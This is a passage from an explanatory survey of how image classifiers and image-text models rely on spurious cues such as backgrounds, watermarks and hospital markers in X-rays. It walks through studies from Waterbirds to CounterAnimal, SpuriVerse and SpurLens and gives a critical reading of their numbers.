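Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to change the background of an image and nothing else. They took bird photographs from a collection that includes the outline of every bird, cut out each bird, and pasted it onto a scene from another collection. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

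In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on their usual background, so the background agreement is 0.95. There are 4,795 training pictures, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. The other group sizes follow approximately from the percentages:

| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
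| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

In the test set, landbirds and waterbirds are each split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the rare groups have enough pictures for a reliable estimate. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, to match a test set with the same mix of groups.

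The model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The three rows below give its accuracy, in per cent, after ordinary training (ERM) with different measures against overfitting.

| Ordinary training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data, standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 |

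A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the two rare groups. The network trained for one pass came close to this. The network trained for 300 passes classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but got 40% of its worst group wrong on new pictures, as expected if it had memorised many of the exceptions.

Average accuracy varies by only 3.5 points across the three rows, while worst-group accuracy varies by more than 53. Waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of the average, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still score above 98%.

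Ordinary training on Waterbirds gives different accuracies in different setups, so any claim of improvement depends on which baseline it starts from. The worst-group accuracy of 32.2% in the comparison with generative classifiers came from a network trained from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining. Sagawa and colleagues also chose their settings using a balanced validation set, and they point out that this would be harder with a validation set split off from the skewed training data.

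Because the researchers assigned the backgrounds themselves, any difference in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land must come from the background or from how it combines with the pasted bird. Worst-group accuracy doesn't isolate this effect, because it also depends on how common each label is. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, and few of them appear on land. A network that tends to predict the more common label will do badly on waterbirds on land even if it ignores the background.

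### Swapping the background in ImageNet

ImageNet's photographs come from many people and places, and nobody designed the dataset to contain a spurious feature. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers trained on it depend on backgrounds. They grouped some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and put them on new backgrounds.

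Here are the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine broad classes. Accuracy is in per cent, and random guessing would give 11.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
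| Background without the object | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The second row is a control, in which the object sits on a different background of the right kind. The network trained on ImageNet loses 20 points between the original pictures and random backgrounds, but it already loses about 14 of those in the control, partly because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges. Only the remaining six points come from a background that indicates the wrong class. The network trained on nine classes loses 14 points to such backgrounds.

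Xiao and colleagues also found that about 35% of the test pictures "require" their background, meaning that a network classified the original correctly but not the same object on a random background. This comparison doesn't use the control, so the 35% includes pictures that the network got wrong because of the pasting. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class, but this is a worst case over a large pool of backgrounds. The most misleading insect background made the network label 52% of the other objects "insect", while most insect backgrounds misled it far less often.

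In the same study, more accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. Among networks trained on ImageNet, a small one lost 13.6 points, while the three most accurate lost between 6 and 9. It is unclear why training on all of ImageNet helps so much, since finer classes reduced the loss by only 2.3 points and larger training sets had no noticeable effect.

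In 2026 tests by Bersch and colleagues, all 35 models still lost accuracy when the background was less related to the object. These losses aren't directly comparable with those Xiao and colleagues measured, because distinguishing 1,000 classes leaves more room for mistakes than distinguishing nine. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. Bersch and colleagues derived relatedness from the weights of trained classifiers. When they used a database of word meanings instead, the curve of accuracy against relatedness had a different shape.

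Object size makes a large difference. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut out the box around each ImageNet object, shrank it, and pasted it onto either its own background or a random one. Software had removed the original objects from both backgrounds. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 with the object centred in the picture, and the last column gives the drop for ConvNeXt, a stronger network.

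| Share of the picture covered by the box | Own background | Random background | Drop | Drop for ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.4 | 55.9 | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| 14% | 62.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 |
| 6% | 45.8 | 11.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |

When the background changes, the ResNet-50 loses about a quarter of its correct answers at the largest object size and three quarters at the smallest. At the smallest size, moving the object to a corner reduces its accuracy on random backgrounds from 11.8% to 6.8%. The log-odds calculation predicts this pattern for blurry cows. The pattern rarely appears in ImageNet's own test pictures, because their objects are usually near the centre and fill about half the frame on average.

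The rectangular boxes include a little of the original surroundings, and some of the random backgrounds contain objects that the annotators missed. These artefacts of the method affect the absolute accuracies, but they don't easily explain why accuracy drops so much more for small objects.

### Cues that trigger a label without the object

A cow that a classifier fails to recognise on a beach is one kind of error. An empty field that it labels "cow" is another, and background swaps don't test for it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such features in four steps:

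1. Just before its final answer, the network describes a picture with 2,048 numbers. Multiply each by its weight for one class, such as "hummingbird". Apart from a constant, the products add up to the score for that class.
2. Across the training pictures of hummingbirds, find the directions in which these products vary most. Each direction tends to correspond to a different kind of hummingbird picture, and the score splits into one contribution from each.
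3. For each of the 128 strongest directions, start from a plain grey image and change its pixels to increase that contribution. Keep the ten resulting images that the network labels "hummingbird" most confidently.
4. Have a person compare these images with the training pictures that score highest in the same direction. If they consistently show something other than a hummingbird, the feature is spurious.

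The third step needs a network trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels, since an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. A person needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes. One was a bird feeder for the hummingbird class, which is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. Others were graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

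Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Several ordinary networks labelled feeders without birds as "hummingbird", along with some pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The features therefore affect networks other than the one used in the search, and they come mainly from the training pictures that all these networks share.

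For 100 of the features, they collected 75 such photographs each and measured how well a network could separate them from real pictures of the class. The measure is AUC (area under the curve), which for hummingbirds is the probability that a random picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a random picture of an empty feeder, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The network used in the search averaged 0.63. Among networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, a ConvNeXt scored 0.80 and the best scored 0.88. Training the ConvNeXt first on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, raised its score to 0.91. Some of the cues, including the feeder, are classes of their own in that version, so the network was trained to tell a feeder from a hummingbird.

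The collection includes only photographs that at least two of four networks had already mislabeled, so these scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in use. The test is good for comparing networks and for proving that a cue is enough by itself.

The cue can also be something added to the picture, such as a watermark. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have one. A ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the whole validation set.

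One study added a transparent watermark to every validation picture. It used the Chinese word for "shortcut" because the presence of a watermark mattered more than its text. The table shows the results for networks trained only on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Change for all classes (points) | Change for cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
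| RegNet | 80.8 | −14.1 | +32 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |

The carton cue probably explains only part of the ResNet-50's drop in accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. With the watermark, the average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. That rise is far too small to account for a drop of 26.7 points, so most of the newly misclassified pictures must have received other labels. The watermark also runs across the middle of the picture and covers part of the object, which would make any class harder to recognise.

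The last column is better evidence that the networks use the watermark as a cue. Covering part of a carton can't make it easier to recognise, yet accuracy on cartons rose by 30 to 40 points, or 15 to 20 of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set. Using a larger network also helped least here. The largest lost only 3.5 points overall, but its accuracy on cartons rose almost as much as the others'.

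### Recognising the hospital in an X-ray

In medicine, a similar cue can come from where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

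The researchers trained the same type of network on data from Mount Sinai, the NIH, or both, and used the Indiana data only for testing. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it.

| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
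| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the two, but this apparent big improvement showed up only when the test mixed the institutions. Within Mount Sinai, it did no better than the network trained there, and within the NIH, it did slightly worse than the NIH network.

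Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from Mount Sinai a higher score than every X-ray from the NIH. On the pooled data, it reached an AUC of 0.861. In about 73% of all possible pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. The rule ranks all of these pairs correctly. When both X-rays come from the same place, it has to guess and gets about half right, so its AUC should be about 0.86.

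A network could apply a rule based on the hospital, because X-rays contain traces of where they were taken. A network trained to identify the institution was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. The markers showing the patient's left or right side helped identify the hospital, as did many other areas of the image.

None of this proves that the pneumonia network used which hospital an X-ray came from, so Zech and colleagues tested this by changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. They drew 10,000 patients from each and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test data from the two institutions. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one institution as at the other, its score rose on the pooled data and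 fell in Indiana. This happened whichever institution had the higher rate, so the cause was the difference in rates and not something else about Mount Sinai.

The network had learned something about the disease, or at least about the patients, as well as recognising the hospital. It scored 0.805 and 0.733 within single institutions, where recognising the institution could not have helped. It even had the highest score of the three networks in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the uncertainty is large. The main problem was that the pooled test overestimated how well the network would perform in a new hospital, giving a score of 0.93 when the actual score was about 0.82.

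Radiology classifiers can also do worse on new patients from the same institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose data were collected over a mostly later period. Moving to a new hospital also remained a problem after the networks of 2018, as the ordinary classifier of tissue slides in the 2025 comparison with generative classifiers still did much worse at a new hospital.

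### The right outline with the wrong name

The wildlife detectors were better at finding animals at new locations than the classifiers were at naming them. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, found a similar gap within a single model. They studied segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture. Such a network can miss part of the animal, or it can outline the animal correctly but give it the wrong name.

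One version of Waterbirds labels each pixel "landbird", "waterbird" or "background". Unlike the original, it has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, so a rare label can't explain a failure. The background matched the bird type in 50% of the pictures in one training set and 95% in another, and the two sets were almost the same size. The test set was balanced. The table shows how models trained with the most common method classified the bird pixels, in per cent.

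| Network | Background agreement in training | Correct bird | Wrong bird | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50% | 91.6 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 83.4 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| MiT-B2 | 50% | 91.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| MiT-B2 | 95% | 87.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |

With the stronger correlation, the ResNet-50 assigned the wrong class to more than twice as many pixels, while the share it missed rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Sometimes a single bird was labeled part landbird and part waterbird. Achara and colleagues also tried three other training methods, and the share of pixels assigned the wrong class rose in all eight combinations of method and network.

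They repeated the experiment with unaltered photographs of cats and dogs, where the spurious feature was whether the photo was taken indoors or outdoors. The result was weaker, with the share of misclassified pixels rising in six of the eight combinations and falling in two. For the ResNet-50 with the common method, it rose from 8.4% to 11.6%, and for MiT-B2 from 2.5% to 3.3%.

In a follow-up test on images with the background painted over in a uniform colour, the networks trained with 95% agreement still tended to confuse the two animals more often than those trained with 50%. Since the misleading background was gone, the strong correlation must also have made the networks worse at telling the animals themselves apart. This fits accounts of training in which a network stops learning about the object once it can classify the image confidently from the background.

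Bersch and colleagues found another sign that a network can retain information about an object it misnames. A Vision Transformer divides the picture into small patches and collects information from them in a summary, which determines the label. In some of its failures on mismatched backgrounds, many patches indicated the correct object but the summary did not. Using the patches to re-rank the possible labels raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although the researchers measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the method. In most of the additional failures on unrelated backgrounds, few patches had identified the object, so poor use of the available information explains only some of the errors.

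### Natural and constructed shifts as evidence

The camera-trap and hospital studies test natural shifts, in which the researchers took the new domain as they found it. They show that large failures happen in practice and measure how much accuracy falls in those particular places, but they are weaker at identifying causes. Beery and colleagues could remove most of the background and still not say what caused the remaining errors. The studies also cover only nine cameras and one outside institution, which gives some idea of how a classifier does in a typical new domain of that kind but hardly any idea of how it does in the worst one.

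In constructed shifts, by contrast, researchers know what they changed, as when they paste the same kinds of birds onto different scenes. But the size of the failure depends on choices they made, such as the 95% in Waterbirds or the watermark on every picture. Pasting itself also lowers accuracy, by 14 points in the control of Xiao and colleagues. A worst-group accuracy of 6.7% on Waterbirds therefore doesn't predict accuracy on any real collection of bird photographs.

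Correlations as strong as the constructed ones can also occur in ordinary photographs. Before Achara and colleagues selected their cat and dog images, they sorted a larger pool of ordinary photographs by setting. According to their counts, about 94% of the cats in a recognisable setting were indoors and about 94% of the dogs were outdoors, almost exactly the correlation they call a stress test.

Selecting real pictures in different proportions combines some of the advantages of both approaches. Zech and colleagues did this with their X-rays, and Achara and colleagues with their cats and dogs. The pictures have no rough edges from pasting, and the researchers still control the correlation. The increase in wrongly named pixels was smaller for the cats and dogs than for the pasted birds, by about half for the ResNet-50. This may mean that pasted pictures exaggerate the problem, but the two tests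 differ in too many other ways to be sure. Selection also can't hold everything else constant, because a cat photographed in a garden may be further from the camera than a cat on a sofa.

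## Whether large image-text models still depend on the background

Most of the classifiers in those experiments learned from ImageNet or smaller collections, in which every picture has one label from a fixed list. Many newer systems build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from pictures on the web and the text that accompanies them. The versions discussed below used between about 400 million and 2 billion such pairs, which surely include some pictures of cows on beaches.

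### What the training rewards

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the similarity s_ij between every picture i and every caption j. The loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is low if the picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and a matching loss does the same for each caption. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of cow." for every possible label, and the model picks the closest sentence. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification, because it needs no labelled pictures for the task.

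This loss doesn't require the model to find the cow. If the other captions in the batch describe kitchens and cars, a green field is enough to match a picture with "our cow Daisy". A caption such as "cow on a beach" helps more because it names the animal and the background separately. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue from theory that CLIP's loss gives no more protection against spurious features than ordinary training with labels. They found the same when they fine-tuned CLIP models (trained them further) on data with artificial spurious features.

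A *multimodal language model*, such as GPT-4o or LLaVA, answers questions about pictures. In a common design, a vision encoder, often taken from CLIP, describes each patch of the picture with a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. A bias in the encoder can therefore affect the answer. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) makes this argument formally. It argues that when a background is correlated with a label in the pictures but not in the text, the correlation persists in the combined data if the pictures and text are only weakly related.

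More data weakens a correlation only if the correlation is weaker in the new pictures. More pictures from the two countries in the running example would leave the background agreement at 85% and its log-odds at 1.73. Adding an equal number of pictures from places with 50% agreement would lower the pooled agreement to 67.5% and the log-odds to 0.73. The web may supply pictures from such places, but it also adds correlations for thousands of other objects, including any that arise from what people like to photograph.

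### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for correlations that CLIP models had picked up from the web. They constructed it in four steps:

1. For each of a set of animals from ImageNet's list of classes, they collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal or a largely hidden animal.
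3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph with one of 14 categories, such as snow, grass or sky.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

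The result covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, for the model that chose the groups, a ViT-B/32 trained on a public collection called LAION400M:

| Animal | Drop in points | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | 45.9 | 87.76 (against the sky) | 41.84 (in a tree) |
| Dung beetle | 39.9 | 56.92 (on earth) | 17.02 (on a hand) |
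| Polar bear | 26.7 | 97.62 (on snow) | 70.91 (on grass) |
| Black swan | 24.8 | 93.63 (on water) | 68.87 (on earth) |
| Flamingo | 24.3 | 79.70 (in water) | 55.45 (against the sky) |

Wang and colleagues chose the groups in a way that guarantees a drop for this model. On average, each animal has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. If the model were right half the time on both, the difference in accuracy between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about 6 points. Chance could therefore easily produce a difference of 5 points, especially between the best and worst of several backgrounds. It can't explain drops of 25 to 45 points, but it probably adds something to the average drop.

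Models that were not used to choose the groups give a fairer estimate. The table below lists the model used to choose the groups first, followed by some of the others. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the accuracies.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 | 1.9 |
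| ViT-B/16 | LAION400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 | 1.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION400M | 80.90 | 63.31 | 17.59 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN2B | 90.77 | 80.55 | 10.22 | 2.1 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 | 1.9 |

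Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the drop by only 1 or 2 points. Among networks trained on LAION2B, larger ones had smaller drops, from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest. Data quality also mattered. A ViT-L/14 lost about 10 points instead of 16 when trained on DataComp1B or DFN2B, whose makers filtered the pairs more strictly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data reduce the reliance on spurious features. With these improvements, accuracy does drop by fewer percentage points between the easy photographs and the hard ones. But the better models also made fewer mistakes on the easy photographs, and the ratio of errors hardly changed. Every model in the table made between 1.6 and 2.1 times as many mistakes on the hard group as on the easy one. The best models make far fewer errors overall, but an unusual background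 still roughly doubles the risk of one.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the easy and hard groups than CLIP models did. Earlier tests had suggested the opposite, but Wang and colleagues point out that researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. They acknowledge that they biased CounterAnimal the other way, by choosing photographs partly because a CLIP model got them wrong. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses, but not which kind is more robust in general.

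### How much of the drop is due to the background?

CounterAnimal can't separate the effect of the background from the effect of the animal's pose, because the pose changes with the background. A flamingo in the sky is flying, for example, while a flamingo in water is usually standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi raise this objection in *Concept Regions Matter* (November 2025) and try to measure how many errors the background causes.

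Their method groups the patches of a picture into clusters that the model represents similarly, such as water or feathers. It then blocks the clusters one at a time and records how much the similarity between the picture and the chosen label falls. The clusters that produce the largest drops form a heat map. An error counts as background-driven if the heat map mostly overlaps the background, and as foreground-driven if it mostly overlaps the animal. For foreground-driven errors, the method uses GPT-4o to judge whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

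A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors were 6.23% for the easy group and 7.26% for the hard group. If these are shares of the errors, as the context suggests, they amount to 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. The background would then explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimal.

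This is a serious objection, but the method probably undercounts the background's influence. The heat map shows what makes the picture similar to the chosen label, but the error depends on why that label scored higher than the right one. Suppose a model labels a jaguar "cheetah". The spotted coat raises the similarity to both labels by 0.20, and dry grass raises only the similarity to "cheetah", by 0.02. The heat map for "cheetah" will show the coat, and the error will count as a confusion between similar animals. But without the grass, the two labels would have tied. As in the log-odds calculation, a weak background cue can decide the answer when the animal's appearance fits two labels about equally well.

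Agarwal and colleagues' own test set, COVAR, also points to a larger effect. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 different settings, from a beach to a kitchen. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points lower than on the original pictures. It barely fell for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. A change of pose should not explain this, since the object is meant to stay the same. However, the editing model may have altered the objects or left artefacts, and the comparison has no control in which the object gets a new background of the usual kind. In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, two networks each lost about 20 points on random backgrounds, but a new background of the usual kind accounted for about 6 of those points in the network trained on nine classes and about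 14 in the one trained on all of ImageNet.

Together, these results suggest that CLIP's accuracy does depend on the background, but that the drops on CounterAnimal exaggerate how much.

### Misleading cues in questions about pictures

Researchers can't easily list every spurious correlation in billions of web pictures, so Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), looked for them in a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself then attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those attributions.

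Yang and colleagues tested each cue by generating ten pictures with it and ten without it, without changing the right answer. In one question about the weather, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining. They kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. This left 124 correlations, each with one original picture and ten generated ones, for a total of 1,364 questions.

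A 30-point difference is only three pictures out of ten. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time, the cue would still pass this check 13% of the time, and it could pass on any of three models. Some of the 124 cases may therefore be false alarms, although the human review should have removed many of those. The strict filters probably also discarded many real cases, so the 124, about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, are not an estimate of how often spurious cues mislead it.

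Backgrounds are only one of the six categories in SpuriVerse. In 37.1% of the cases, the model relied on the most prominent thing in the picture. In 33.1%, it relied on objects that often appear together, for instance by reporting that someone walking with ski poles is skiing.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the accuracy of six of them in per cent. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four source tests.

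| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.26 | 47.21 | 82.18 |
| o3 | 31.94 | 50.34 | 85.05 |
| o4-mini | 33.87 | 50.45 | 83.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.65 | 41.21 | 76.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.32 | 35.27 | 81.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.00 | 41.60 | 77.87 |
| Random guessing | 40.70 | 40.70 | 40.70 |

The best score on the original pictures was 35.0%, below random guessing. GPT-4o's low score means little, because Yang and colleagues selected questions it had got wrong. The other 14 models' below-chance scores are more informative. If the questions were merely hard, scores would fall towards chance, so scores below chance suggest that the models tend to pick the same wrong answer. The test is still a collection of known failures, so accuracy on ordinary questions is a better guide to everyday use.

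A warning in the prompt helped more than Yang and colleagues' summary suggests. They asked three models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.13% to 41.94%, and the other two models gained about 14 points each. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most about 2 points. Even with the warning, the best model got only 51.61% of the original pictures right.

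### Can a model learn to distrust shortcuts in general?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the correlations and tested them on others. They kept all the pictures of each correlation in the same split, so the test correlations were new to the fine-tuned models. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | New correlations, Llama | New correlations, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
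|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.60 | 35.20 | 73.44 | 81.20 |
| Original pictures | 59.20 | 45.60 | 66.48 | 81.36 |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.00 | 78.40 | 56.80 | 67.20 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.80 | 34.40 | 71.20 | 79.84 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.20 | 64.80 | 64.72 | 74.48 |

Training on varied misleading cues roughly doubled accuracy on new ones, while training on ordinary questions had little effect. The test has only about 25 original pictures per split, but gains of around 40 points are much too large to be noise, so the models learned something that applies beyond the cues in training.

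It is less clear what the models learned. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 16.6 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the models need shortcuts to perform normally. Another explanation that fits the results is that the models learned to reject the obvious answer. Every picture in the training set contains something that points to a wrong answer, so a model could do well on it this way. The same habit would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

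Llama gained 38.4 points on misleading questions but lost 16.6 on ordinary ones, so its overall accuracy would improve only if more than 30% of the questions it receives were misleading. For Qwen, the threshold is 24%. Mixing in ordinary questions lowers the threshold to about a fifth for both models. Fine-tuning Qwen on the original pictures alone did not measurably reduce its accuracy on ordinary questions, but it raised accuracy on misleading ones by only about 10 points.

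### Missing objects and imagined ones

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model misses an object that is present, such as a fire hydrant in a warehouse, and how often it reports one that is absent, such as a hydrant in an empty street. For each object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it, and a detector scores how clearly each of these cues appears in every photograph. The researchers then ask the model, in three wordings, whether it sees the object, and compare its answers on the photographs with the highest and lowest scores. They report the cue that makes the largest difference.

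Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of the hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places. When there was no hydrant, it falsely reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the usual cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent.

An earlier version of the paper gives these rates, in per cent, at which models reported an object that was not there:

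| Model | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.1 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 8.3 | 0.6 | 16.1 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 18.8 | 1.4 | 20.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.6 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 1.1 |

The latest version reports a 26-fold increase for GPT-4o-mini when the cue is present. Such ratios are unstable because they divide by a rate close to zero, so differences in percentage points are easier to interpret. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for reporting a bird was a feeder, similar to the one that led ImageNet classifiers to predict "hummingbird".

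Choosing the largest of many differences inflates the result. Suppose a model recognises an object in 80% of photographs whatever else they show. Two sets of 100 photographs would then typically differ by 5 or 6 points by chance, and the largest of 20 or 30 such differences would be around 11. Chance may therefore explain part of the 20-point drop in recognition. The effect is smaller when models report objects that aren't there, because rates of 1% to 3% vary less by chance, and the largest difference would typically be 3 to 5 points. The measured COCO gaps of 9 to 18 points are therefore stronger evidence. Hosseini and colleagues also compared their gaps with a random baseline and found them statistically significant. They warn that the results can't be used to rank models.

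Simple classifiers trained directly on the vision encoder's numbers showed a gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model on the same pictures. This suggests that much of the bias is already present in the encoder.

Changing the prompt mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first reduced the rate of imagined objects from 9.5% to 4.0% when the cue was present, but it also reduced recognition from 91.9% to 82.3% when the cue was absent. Telling it to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised the rate of imagined objects to 16.4%. The SpuriVerse result was more encouraging, perhaps because its prompt made the models name the misleading features before answering.

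### What a benchmark score can hide

*MM-SPUBENCH* covers a wider range of cues, with 2,400 four-option questions on nine types of bias, including background, lighting, relative size and viewing angle. It uses pictures for which a CLIP model ranked the right label below its first few guesses but not too far down the list. GPT-4V then wrote questions that describe the object through its surroundings, such as "the item next to the hygiene products" for a boot in a bathroom, and wrong options that fit those surroundings.

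In June 2024, GPT-4V had the highest zero-shot average, at 80.90%, followed by GPT-4o at 77.97% and Claude 3 Opus at 77.18%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.71% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 50.06% with a 13-billion-parameter one. Backgrounds were not the hardest type of question, since GPT-4V scored 83.58% on them but only 67.60% on relative size.

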